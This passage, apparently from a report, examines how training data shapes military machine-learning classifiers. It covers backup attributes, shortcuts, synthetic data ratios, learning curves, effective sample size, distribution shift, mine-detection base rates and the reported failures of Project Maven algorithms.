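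They did so by dividing the attributes into *primary* ones, which the function should normally receive, and *secondary* ones, which are backups. The training set included instances in which secondary attributes replaced missing primary ones, so that the function would learn to decide without its best information. In the example of the birds and drones, speed would be primary and height secondary. A cut-off on speed classified all six contacts correctly. Without speed, the best cut-off on height gets five right, which is still much better than no answer. A backup helps only if it comes from a different source, since both speed and height are lost if the radar that supplies them fails completely.

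Nagy's 2022 paper recommends that the requirements for a system state what share of the training instances should have missing or sparse data, so that the developer does not decide this by default. It also recommends setting expected success rates for different mixtures of primary and secondary attributes, because a single average would hide the drop from six correct answers to five.

### Why images are harder

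The sandbox filter works because some speeds are physically impossible. A blurred photograph may break no such limit, because every pixel can have an ordinary value. For images blurred by a faulty camera, Nagy suggests a second algorithm, trained on a combination of primary and secondary attributes, that runs when no class reaches the first algorithm's threshold. The second algorithm does not run if the first scores a blurred image above the threshold for the wrong class.

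A single source can't be both broken and silent, so Modality 2 has fewer combinations to cover. But when the camera works and the image contains nothing useful, classification is impossible because there are no secondary attributes to use instead. If the single source is a combined stream from several sensors, a fault in one sensor may also be hard to spot once its data has merged with the rest. In Modality 3, the camera may blur just as a radio link drops out.

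Realistic training examples of these faults are also difficult to produce. An engineer can easily delete a number from a table, but a simulated blur across several slices of the same object must be consistent from slice to slice, and the engineer may have to repeat the work for hundreds of slight variations and dozens of attributes. Somebody has to look at each recorded image and note which attributes are visible.

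### Things the function should not recognise

A training set also needs negative examples, meaning things the function should not recognise. The radar function has only two possible answers, so it would classify a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second as a drone. One remedy is to have the function give no answer when no class scores above a threshold. Nagy's 2022 paper describes a function trained on cats and dogs that correctly gives no answer for a picture of a coffee cup because neither class scores high enough. But the same paper warns that surprising inputs can cause "radical, undesirable failures" in deep neural networks, so a low score for the coffee cup is not guaranteed. It is safer to include helicopters in the training set with their own label.

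No programme can collect every object that is not a drone, and the most useful negative examples are likely to be near misses, meaning objects that closely resemble one. For the sandbox robots, pictures of neighbours who resemble the recipient from the side would train the recognition network better than pictures of lamp posts. Near misses matter even more when developers widen the range of things a function accepts. Nagy mentions a phone that does not recognise its owner in a headband. Training it on headbands fixes this, but making it less strict could also let strangers in. Nagy therefore asks developers for a formal analysis of how much security they give up for versatility.

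### Attributes that are not independent

A long list of attributes can contain less information than it seems to if the attributes are not independent. For example, a smile moves both corners of the mouth, so Nagy argues that it would be wrong to count the corners as two attributes.

The effect is easy to calculate for naive Bayes, one of the candidate algorithms for the sandbox planner. This algorithm treats all attributes as independent. Suppose that a certain speed is four times as common among drones as among birds, and that drones and birds are equally common overall. The odds that a contact with that speed is a drone are 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose that the engineers also include the Doppler shift, the change in radio frequency from which the radar calculated the speed. The algorithm multiplies four by four and raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, although the radar has measured nothing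 new.

### Shortcuts

Sometimes a label correlates with a feature of the background rather than of the object. If a function learns to rely on such a feature, machine-learning researchers say that it has learned a shortcut. The best-known example is a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network performed perfectly on held-out photographs, then failed in the field. Somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

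The story is probably a legend. Versions disagree about the weather, whose tanks they were and how the mistake was discovered. None can be traced to a published experiment with data that anyone could check, so the story should not count as evidence about military systems.

As a warning for certification, Delseny and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions on other photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier, and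 only 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had produced the answer, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment was small and the researchers had deliberately skewed the data, so it doesn't show how common shortcuts are. It does show that people with relevant training can look at a classifier's mistakes and miss the pattern. In safety guidance for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include the possibility that "irrelevant features dominate" among the doubts about training data that a developer should answer.

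The Navy's use of backup attributes makes it harder to guard against shortcuts. Nagy's 2022 paper suggests the background environment as one of the less important attributes that could stand in for missing primary ones. Snow is reasonable evidence for a wolf when fog hides the animal, but it becomes a shortcut if the function still relies on it when the animal is in plain view. A training set that uses background as a backup therefore also needs examples in which the object is visible and the background is misleading.

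### Why developers use synthetic data

Many of the examples a weapon's training set needs have never been recorded. Attacks on ships are rare, and a sonar survey requires special equipment and repeated trips to different waters. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, notes that large and representative sets of military images are often too expensive or impossible to collect. Synthetic data can fill some of the gaps. Developers can build scenes with computer graphics, insert objects into real photographs, or create new images with a generative model. A simulator can also supply the labels, because the contents of each scene are already specified.

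The sandbox engineers generated all 15,000 instances for their classifier by simulation, using a random generator to choose the attributes. Such a generator can produce unexpected combinations of wind, speed and range, but it will never produce a kind of decoy that its programmers left out. This limit weakens Nagy's 2022 argument that tens of thousands of random variations make a function more likely to cope with events that nobody predicted. Hofmeijer and colleagues similarly argue that some real variation may be impossible to model, so the gap between synthetic and real data may never close completely.

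### How a simulation's approximations get into the function

Every simulation simplifies, and a function trained on it learns the simplifications as if they were facts. Nagy's example is a simulation that uses a vehicle's average speed in place of its actual speeds. If a simulator gives every bird a speed of 15 metres per second and every drone 35, the function will make no mistakes on simulated tests but will miss real drones that loiter. The simulation has removed the overlap in speed between birds and drones, which was the difficult part of the problem. Nagy reports that unrealistic background noise in synthetic data is a main cause of poor performance after deployment.

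A simulation can be accurate for one target and poor for another. *Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation*, a 2026 paper, compares simulated sonar images with two sets of real ones. The fine texture matched closely, with a divergence below 0.07 on a scale where zero means identical distributions. A reviewer who saw only the texture figures would not know that brightness matched fairly well for sunken aircraft but not for ships, which cast acoustic shadows with more complicated shapes.

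Even an accurate measure of how closely synthetic images resemble real ones may not show how useful they are for training. In *Beyond Pixel Similarity*, Keen, Fraz and Berns (2026) made synthetic sonar images with four versions of a generative model, then ran object detectors trained on real sonar on them. For images from a river, the version with the highest structural similarity to the real images (0.760) gave a score of 0.69 with one of the detectors, where 1 would be perfect. Another version had a slightly lower similarity (0.749), but the same detector scored 0.74 on its images. The images closest to the originals tended to be smoother, which may have removed sharp local detail that detectors use. However, the ranking changed with the detector, and Keen and colleagues did not train any detectors on the synthetic images, so their results do not establish which version would make the best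 training data.

Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which greater variety in synthetic images helped more than greater realism. One approach varies lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that the real world should fall within the range. But careless variety can do harm. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a system may learn to behave wrongly from a simulation with moving trees or impossibly fast pedestrians.

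### Mixing synthetic and real data

In recent studies, synthetic data has mostly worked better as a supplement to real data than as a replacement. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), detectors trained on up to 500 synthetic images did far worse than one trained on 160 real images. At best, they beat a detector trained on only a tenth of the real images. Combining real and synthetic images helped, most notably when real images were scarcest.

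How much synthetic data to add is less clear. *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025) gives these detection scores for pressure gauges:

| Real images | Synthetic images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.936 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.962 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.928 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.868 |

Adding an equal number of synthetic images helped, adding three times as many did slight harm, and replacing half of the real images did the most harm. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) reports a benefit at much higher ratios. The counting error was lowest with seven synthetic images for each real one, 7.6% below the error with real images alone, and the benefit disappeared only beyond about 22 to one.

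Synthetic data can replace more of the real data when the task is easier. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a function that detects bubbles in an automated laboratory, trained on a fixed total of 2,240 images. Accuracy hardly changed when a quarter of the images were synthetic and stayed above 99% when three quarters were. It fell markedly only when all the images were synthetic.

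One reason that too much synthetic data can hurt is that it outvotes the real data. In ordinary training every image has equal weight, so at 22 to one the real images account for only 1/23, or about 4%, of the penalty that training tries to minimise. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) avoids this by fixing the balance in advance. If *R* is the average penalty on real images and *S* the average on synthetic ones, training minimises

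α*R* + (1 − α)*S*,

with α set to 0.5, so the real images keep half of the weight however many synthetic ones there are. Under this rule, performance kept improving as the amount of synthetic data grew. A limit on the ratio of synthetic to real images would therefore be a poor safety requirement unless it also took account of how training weights them.

Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study of military vehicles in which combining a limited number of real images with synthetic ones significantly improved a detector's ability to tell similar vehicles apart. They suggest that real images may correct a detector's reliance on an artefact that reveals the answer in every synthetic image, because the real images lack that artefact. They regard the reason for the improvement as an open question.

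These findings are in tension with Navy advice. When real recordings are scarce, Nagy's 2022 paper recommends prioritising testing and possibly reserving all the recordings for it. Independent test data is essential, but the first few real examples seem to help training most, so reserving them all for testing could make the function worse, even though its performance would be measured better. A programme with a few hundred recordings would probably do best to divide them between training and testing, with all recordings from any one voyage in the same set.

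### Can anyone show that data is representative?

Engineers who use synthetic data need to know what the training set should resemble. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample matches the distribution of operating conditions if that distribution is unknown. Images are harder still, because there is often no agreed list of characteristics to compare. Mammograms are an exception. Delseny and colleagues describe a collection of nearly 90,000, all showing the same part of the body and taken with carefully calibrated equipment, so most of the variation comes from factors doctors can name, such as age. No comparable list exists for everything a camera might see in an open environment. Delseny and colleagues conclude that engineers can detect some unrepresentative sets of such images but cannot guarantee a representative one.

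Picard and colleagues describe a practical check for the railway camera's images. A program calculates the height of the sun in every image from the time and location, then compares the results with the distribution in the specification. No category may be off by more than 10%. This check shows that the images match the specification, but people must still judge whether the specification matches the railway. A navy could use weather records to check sea states in the same way, but it has no such records of how an enemy will behave in a future war.

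Because of these difficulties, some members of the group behind the white paper proposed requiring representativeness only of the test data. This idea was "still very controversial", in the paper's words. Critics replied that developers would discover weaknesses in the training set late, when fixing them would cost more, and that the change would remove one layer of checking.

### Whether to mirror the field or add rare dangers

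Even if developers knew the true proportions, they might not want to copy them. Picard and colleagues recommend that classes appear in the training set in the same proportions as in operation, but they allow justified departures "to orient the system towards safety". Nagy's 2022 paper recommends both roughly equal classes and proportions that match deployment, which are incompatible for a function that must detect rare attacks.

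The proportion of attacks in a training set affects the probabilities a function learns. Suppose one drone swarm in a hundred is an attack, and 40% of attacking swarms and 10% of harmless ones fly in a tight formation. Out of 10,000 swarms, 40 attacking and 990 harmless ones will fly in a tight formation, so the true chance that such a swarm is an attack is 40 in 1,030, or about 4%. A function trained on equal numbers of attacking and harmless swarms would estimate the chance at 80%, and the ship might fire on harmless drones. A function trained on the true proportions could get the 4% right, but a set of 1,000 swarms would contain only ten attacks, about four of them in tight formation, which is very little to learn from.

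Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by training on extra attacks and then correcting the result. In this case, they would divide the odds of 4 to 1 by 99, which brings the answer back to 4%. The correction needs an estimate of how common attacks are, which could change overnight if a war began. Keeping that estimate in a separate formula makes it easy to update without retraining the function and reviewing it again, as would be necessary if the estimate were built into the training set.

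The canola study varied the mix of branch counts in 18,000 synthetic images in steps, from equal numbers of plants with each count to the proportions in the real data. Of these steps, the one just short of the real proportions gave the best result, and a smoothed distribution did slightly better. This is some evidence for staying close to the real proportions while adding extra rare cases. However, the study measured success by average error, which depends mainly on common plants. For a warship, one missed attack may matter more than hundreds of correct decisions about harmless drones, so the case for adding examples of rare dangers is stronger.

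The proposal to relax the requirement for training data is therefore reasonable with respect to proportions, provided that the set still covers the foreseeable dangers. But if test data must mirror the field, a test of 1,000 swarms would also contain only ten attacks, and a function that missed all ten would still score 99%. The test set needs extra attacks too, with a separate score for each class.

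Another reason not to rely on recorded proportions is that an enemy could manipulate them. Cruz and colleagues warn that an enemy could send small, harmless swarms towards a ship until its software learned to ignore them, and then attack with a similar swarm. This could work against any function that learns in use or that engineers retrain on recent encounters. The deception would work better the more faithfully the training data reproduced those encounters.

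## How much training data is enough

A training set with the right mix of examples can still be too small. Ranjeev Mittu, a branch head at the Naval Research Laboratory, told Federal News Network in about 2019 that it was "not really clear how much data is needed". Researchers can now forecast the amount for particular tasks, but their forecasts vary too widely for a general minimum to make sense. The amount depends on how accurate the function must be, how hard its classes are to tell apart, what kind of model learns them, and how much the examples differ.

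### Learning curves

Engineers usually study the question by training the same kind of function on larger and larger sets and testing each version on held-out examples. A plot of error against set size is a *learning curve*. Many of these curves roughly follow a power law:

error = *a* + *b*/*n*<sup>*c*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of instances, *a* is the error that remains however many instances are added, *b* sets how high the curve starts, and *c* sets how fast it falls. Suppose *a* is 2%, *b* is 100% and *c* is one half. The error is then 12% with 100 instances, 7% with 400, 4.5% with 1,600 and 3.25% with 6,400. With these values, halving the distance to 2% always takes four times as much data, and no amount of data takes the error below 2%. If some birds and drones give identical radar readings, for example, only a new attribute can separate them.

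Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, fitted such curves to chest X-rays. They estimated how many labeled images of each medical condition a network would need to reach a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They compared several networks already trained on other images.

| Condition | ResNet-50 (learned from everyday photographs) | XrayCLIP (learned from chest X-rays) | XraySigLIP (learned from chest X-rays) |
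|---|---|---|---|
| Scarred lungs | 2,545 | 24 | 8 |
| Mass in the lung | over 1 million | 7,605 | 53 |
| Bulging diaphragm | 1,805 | 688 | 8,954 |
| Broken collarbone | over 1 million | 172,000 | over 1 million |

The estimated number of training examples needed ranges from eight to more than a million, even though the type of image and the target score are the same throughout the table. XraySigLIP needs the fewest examples for most conditions, but for a bulging diaphragm it needs more than the network trained on everyday photographs does.

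The estimates are also uncertain, because they extrapolate from curves fitted to 50 cases or fewer. For collapsed lung tissue, the forecast was that XraySigLIP would need 67 cases, but it scored only 0.81 after training on every available case. Unless fewer than 67 cases were available, the forecast was too optimistic.

Some learning curves do not have the expected shape. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured curves for common algorithms on 265 datasets and found that about 14% were significantly irregular. In some, the error rose as the training set grew, and in others it stayed level and then dropped suddenly. The algorithms tested include several candidates for the Navy's sandbox planner. Only 3% of the curves for random forests and 5% of those for logistic regression were irregular, but the figure for naive Bayes was between 8% and 28%, depending on the version. The paper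 also found that formulas fit irregular curves poorly, so a developer who chose naive Bayes would have more reason to measure the curve at full size than to extrapolate it.

Even a well-behaved learning curve shows the error only on data similar to the test set. If neither the training set nor the test set contains slow drones, training on another thousand fast ones may bring the radar function's measured error close to zero without helping it to recognise a slow one.

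### Underfitting and overfitting

A learning curve can also level off because the function is too simple for the task, which engineers call *underfitting*. A single cut-off on height cannot separate birds from drones that fly at the same heights, however many contacts it is trained on. The opposite fault is *overfitting*, where a function reproduces chance details of its training set. A function that memorised the heights of the three training birds (60, 80 and 120 metres) and called everything else a drone would make no mistakes in training, but it would misclassify a bird at 90 metres.

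Engineers distinguish underfitting from overfitting by comparing a function's error on the training set with its error on held-out examples. If both errors are high, the function is probably underfitting. If only the held-out error is high, it is probably overfitting, and a larger training set may help.

Sonar researchers have often used small networks to avoid overfitting, because they have little labelled data. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, found that this caution can reduce accuracy. They used sonar images of the seabed from three locations, about 18,500 from each, and tested every network on a location it had not been trained on. Although all the networks learned their training images almost perfectly, which can be a sign of overfitting, enlarging one design from 23 million to 58 million parameters raised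 its score at the unseen locations from 80 to 90 out of 100. A network with fewer than one million parameters scored 55.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Moore and colleagues chose each network's settings by its average performance at the same three locations. Enlarging another design to 303 million parameters also brought no improvement. But the results are evidence against any safety rule that ties training set size to network size. Requiring more training examples than parameters would have excluded all of the better networks.

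### Starting from a pretrained model

The better sonar networks were *pretrained*, meaning that they had already learned from a large, general collection of everyday photographs before being trained on sonar. Every design that Moore and colleagues tested with and without pretraining did better with it, and one rose from 20 to 79. In a smaller comparison, photographs were a better starting point than radar or ultrasound images, although those look more like sonar. Moore and colleagues suggest that the size and variety of the photograph collection may explain this.

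Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels a task needs. *A100* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on pictures of plants recognised 32 crops with about 98% accuracy, using about 284 labelled images per crop. Pretraining brings similar savings on tables of attributes, the kind of data the sandbox planner uses. *TabPFN* (2025) discusses a pretrained model whose developers reported that it beat all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 instances. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a later version handles 50,000 instances, more than three times the size of the sandbox set.

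There is some evidence that the savings extend to military sensors. *RSOD* (2026) describes a sonar detector that used labels for only 5% of its training images, learned from the rest without labels, and performed about as well as a baseline trained on all the labels. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 1,170 sonar images containing 437 mine-like objects. A small network pretrained on unlabelled patches of those images, then trained on the labelled objects, scored 0.935 out of 1 at separating mine-like objects from everything else. DINOv3, a general-purpose model pretrained on 1.7 billion images, scored 0.922 after similar training.

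The difference between the two models is small, given that the test had only 86 patches and scores varied by about 0.02 between training runs. The test was also easier than a real survey because the small network's pretraining included the test images without their labels. The small network still missed about 9% of the mine-like objects. The experiment does support the claim that a few hundred labelled objects can be enough for a high score on images from the same collection.

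Results are much worse when conditions change. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, tested pretrained models at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on radar images of 40 kinds of vehicle. One was a general-purpose image model. Another had the same design but also learned from about 178,000 unlabelled radar images. Both then trained on labelled vehicles, and these are their accuracies:

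| Difference between training and test images | General-purpose model | With extra radar pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Steeper view from above | 45.6% | 63.8% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 34.8% | 66.0% |
| More cluttered background | 23.0% | 47.6% |

A programme that tested only in matched conditions would see 99% and might conclude it had enough data. The extra radar images helped most where conditions differed most, and they needed no labels. However, 68,000 of them came from the same collection as the test images, so the model may already have seen similar backgrounds and angles. This is a reason for a navy to keep recordings from as many waters as possible, even if nobody has time to label them. It is also a reason not to apply the figure of 284 labelled images per crop to a weapon.

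### Counting the sandbox's combinations

Nagy considers how much training data is enough by counting the situations the data would have to represent. Each class in the sandbox planner relies on 10 or 11 of the 17 attributes, some primary and some secondary, and any of them may be missing. Nagy counts 9,580 combinations of present and absent attributes and asks how much data anyone could generate to cover them.

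The count gives a total of 9,580, but its totals for the five classes add up to 9,435. Each class total also wrongly includes the numbers of attributes. For the class labelled LT, the combinations add up to 801, but the printed total is 821 because it also includes the 5 primary attributes, the 5 secondary attributes and their sum, 10.

The method also counts some combinations more than once, because it picks two primary attributes to keep and fills the remaining places from all the others, including the other primary ones. A combination with primary attributes A, B and C is counted once when the method keeps A and B, and again when it keeps A and C. Removing the repeats leaves only 1,483 combinations. But the method also fixes how many attributes are present in each class, which is unrealistic because any number of sources can fail.

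A more direct count includes every combination with at least two primary attributes present, regardless of the secondary ones. The five primary attributes of LT can be present or absent in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways. One of these has no primary attributes and five have only one, which leaves 26. Each of the 26 can occur with any of the 32 patterns of secondary attributes, so LT has 26 × 32 = 832 combinations.

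| Class | Primary attributes | Secondary attributes | Nagy's total | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT | 5 | 5 | 821 | 832 |
| MT | 6 | 5 | 3,384 | 1,824 |
| UT | 5 | 6 | 1,178 | 1,664 |
| MR | 6 | 4 | 2,026 | 912 |
| DP | 6 | 4 | 2,026 | 912 |
| Sum | | | 9,435 | 6,144 |

The sandbox's 15,000 simulations would average about 2.4 for each of the 6,144 combinations. If a generator picked combinations at random with equal probability, it would still miss about 9% of them, or some 530. Nagy's conclusion that developers must decide which combinations matter most therefore still holds after the corrections.

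With just ten possible values for each attribute that is present, the number of combinations rises to about 648 billion, or 43 million for every simulation. Nagy points out that the number is infinite if the values are continuous, as speed and distance are.

A finite training set can be enough even when the number of possible combinations is infinite. The radar function learned a cut-off from six contacts and can classify any speed, because similar speeds usually call for the same answer. That assumption fails for small groups of cases that call for a different answer from their neighbours, such as slow drones. The number of combinations therefore roughly indicates how much the function must fill in between its examples, but not how many examples it needs.

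### When 10,000 frames are worth 99

Counting instances can also exaggerate how much information a training set holds. Nagy advises that instances be statistically independent and says that *effective sample size* affects a classifier's performance, but gives no formula for it. Medical statisticians have a formula for patients who attend the same clinic, and it works equally well for sonar frames.

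Suppose that a survey vessel makes 20 passes over the seabed and records 500 frames on each, for a total of 10,000. Frames from one pass share the same weather and much of the same seabed, so they resemble one another. Let σ² be the variance of some measurement across frames, such as brightness, and let ρ be the correlation between any two frames from the same pass. The average of *m* frames from one pass then has a variance of

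σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/*m*.

If the frames were independent, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The pass is therefore equivalent to only *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent frames. With 500 frames and a correlation of 0.2, that is 500/100.8, or about five. All 20 passes together are equivalent to 10,000/100.8, or about 99.

The correction matters even for small groups. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies it to a trial in which each patient receives about ten electrodes and the correlation is also 0.2. The correction raises the number of electrodes needed in each group from 32 to 90.

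Longer passes hardly help, because a group of correlated samples is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows this with the same formula for repeated answers from AI models. If the correlation between frames is 0.2, a pass is worth at most five independent frames, however many it contains.

| Survey | Frames recorded | Independent frames they are worth |
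|---|---|---|
| 20 passes of 500 frames | 10,000 | 99 |
| 20 passes of 1,000 frames | 20,000 | just under 100 |
| 40 passes of 500 frames | 20,000 | 198 |
| 200 passes of 50 frames | 10,000 | 926 |

The formula is exact for an average, but only a guide to how well a function will learn. The correlation also depends on what engineers measure, since frames from one pass may have similar brightness but contain different objects. It may also weaken as frames get further apart. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) reports experiments with simulated data in which neighbouring instances were similar and distant ones were not. Models trained on the more strongly correlated data made larger errors at the same set size, but the learning curves coincided when plotted against effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, nine instances were worth one. The effective sample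 size had no upper limit in this case, because instances far enough apart were almost independent. A long pass that crosses sand, rock and mud might behave this way, while a pass over uniform sand would soon reach its limit.

Robot navigation also improves more with recordings from new places than with longer recordings from the same ones. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained sidewalk robots on recordings from up to 153 locations and tested them on routes in four countries. Doubling the number of training locations reduced navigation failures by about 15%, whereas extra data from the same locations soon stopped helping. At that rate, halving the failures would take about 19 times as many locations. A robot trained on 3,600 hours from elsewhere needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres, compared with 1.86 for one trained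 only on 25 hours from the test site.

*HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes similar results for robots that learn manual tasks. Performance levelled off after about 50 demonstrations per object-environment pair. In a water-pouring task, the score rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. Neither experiment involved sonar, so the exact figures will not apply at sea. But a navy with a fixed number of survey hours would probably learn more by dividing them among many sites than by mapping one site thoroughly.

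### Conditions too rare to record

Even independent instances may leave out a rare condition. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 instances, the chance that it is absent from a random set of 15,000 is

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>15,000</sup> ≈ 22%.

If a condition occurs once in 10,000 instances, a training set of 15,000 would contain 1.5 examples of it on average. A developer would need about 30,000 instances for a 95% chance of even one example, and a million to expect 100.

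Correlation between instances makes the problem worse. Suppose the 15,000 instances are frames from 30 sonar passes, and the rare condition, perhaps an unusual layer of cold water, affects one whole pass in 10,000. The condition still affects one frame in 10,000 over the long run, but the chance that the set contains no example of it is 99.7%.

For some equipment, engineers can create rare conditions as well as simulate them. DVIDS, a US military news service, reported in April 2026 on a Navy project to detect early signs of failure in the high-pressure air compressors that submarines depend on. Failures in service are rare, so engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Philadelphia built a test loop and deliberately caused faults, including air leaks, blocked inlets and problems with the cooling water. They recorded the vibrations with sensor arrays. Their models reduced thousands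 of vibration features to ten indicators that reliably flagged common faults in laboratory tests.

Creating faults deliberately gives engineers as many examples as they have time to produce, with labels they can trust. Like a simulation, it covers only the faults they think of, and a leak they create may not produce the same vibrations as one that develops over years of wear. A weapon programme could use the method to reproduce a failed sensor or a broken radio link by disconnecting it, but an enemy's attack is much harder to stage realistically.

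The Philadelphia tests also took place in a soundproof chamber, free of other shipboard noise. The engineers plan to collect more varied data and test whether the ten indicators still work in real-world conditions.

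## How deployment conditions differ from training data

The difference between a soundproof chamber and a working submarine is an example of what machine-learning researchers call *distribution shift*, where data in use differ statistically from the training data. Nagy wrote in 2022 that the "Achilles heel" of buying an AI system was that nobody could be confident its training data represented "stressful" periods of deployment.

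### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a sonar echo, and *y* the correct answer, such as "mine" or "rock". Two formulas give the probability that a particular input and answer occur together:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*)

Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes between training and use.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Naval example |
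|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | A camera function trained in clear weather goes to sea in snow |
| Changed frequencies (label shift) | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | Half the objects in the training set are mines, but only one in a thousand on the seabed is |
| Changed relation (concept shift) | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*) | An enemy fits its missile boats with the radars that fishing boats use |

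A change in the mix of inputs can raise a function's error rate because the function makes more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Suppose the camera function misclassifies 2% of ships in clear weather and 40% in snow. If 5% of the training and test images show snow, its test error is 3.9%. On a winter patrol where 90% of the images show snow, its error is 36.2%. The error rises because snow images are more common, even though the function and the correct answer for each image are unchanged.

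A change in the relation between signal and vessel type is harder to notice. If a missile boat sends out exactly the signal of a fishing boat, nothing in the signal will look unusual. Somebody has to check what some of the vessels really are, for example by sending an aircraft to look.

Most real shifts change both the inputs and the relation between the inputs and what they indicate. A new sonar produces different images, and a given brightness in those images may also correspond to a harder object than it did before.

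### Overfitting and sensor faults

A function can also fail at sea because it was overfitted or because its sensor is broken. Engineers usually compare training and held-out errors, and they can tell these causes apart by including the error at sea in that comparison.

| Cause of the failure | Error on the training set | Error on held-out data from the same source | Error at sea with a working sensor |
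|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Low | High | High |
| Distribution shift | Low | Low | High |
| Sensor fault | Low | Low | Low |

More data from the same source may fix overfitting but does little to address a shift between training and deployment conditions, and a faulty sensor has to be repaired.

Some problems belong in two rows. The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book about the US military's use of AI, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt an algorithm's tracking of a ship. A second camera would help with that more than additional training pictures of ships taken through a dry lens. But spray is also a normal operating condition for small boats, so a training set without it has a gap.

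### When mines are rare

A detector can become nearly useless if mines are much rarer in deployment than in testing, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a sonar detector finds 95% of mines and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. In a test on 1,000 objects, half of them mines, it flags 475 mines and 25 other objects, so 95% of its alarms are right.

At sea, perhaps one object in a thousand is a mine. If a detector flags 95% of mines and 5% of other objects, then out of 100,000 objects it will flag 95 of the 100 mines and 4,995 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, will be correct.

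In general, if *s* is the share of mines that the detector finds, *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, and *π* the proportion of objects that are mines, the share of alarms that are right is

*sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

If a detector correctly classifies 95% of mines and 95% of other objects, 68% of the objects it flags are mines when one object in ten is a mine, but only 16% are when one in a hundred is. Overall accuracy does not reflect this drop because it is 95% in both cases.

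For half the alarms to be right when one object in a thousand is a mine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 1,050, a rate more than fifty times lower. Repeated looks can also make alarms more reliable. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a mine by 95/5, or 19, so the first alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:999. A second alarm raises the probability to 27% and a third to 87%. But this works only if the looks are independent, and a rock shaped like a mine may well trigger the same sonar on every pass. A camera or a diver would provide a better second look.

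### What happened to the Air Force and Maven algorithms

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a well-known military example of distribution shift, reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. They then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores implied 90%. Simpson was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy, and blamed the training data for both.

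Simpson did not say how many images the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show which change caused the drop in performance. The angle alone could have caused much of it, since a steeper view more than halved one model's accuracy in the Air Force laboratory's radar tests.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and it grew into a targeting system that every US combatant command now uses. More than half of the early algorithms' detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The algorithms improved in Afghanistan but then failed in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, explains that people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

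Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms failed again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats Bloomberg's comparison of the algorithms with soldiers.

| Where | Reported performance | Reported by |
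|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from 2017 | Under 50% of detections correct | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, as reported in 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | York |

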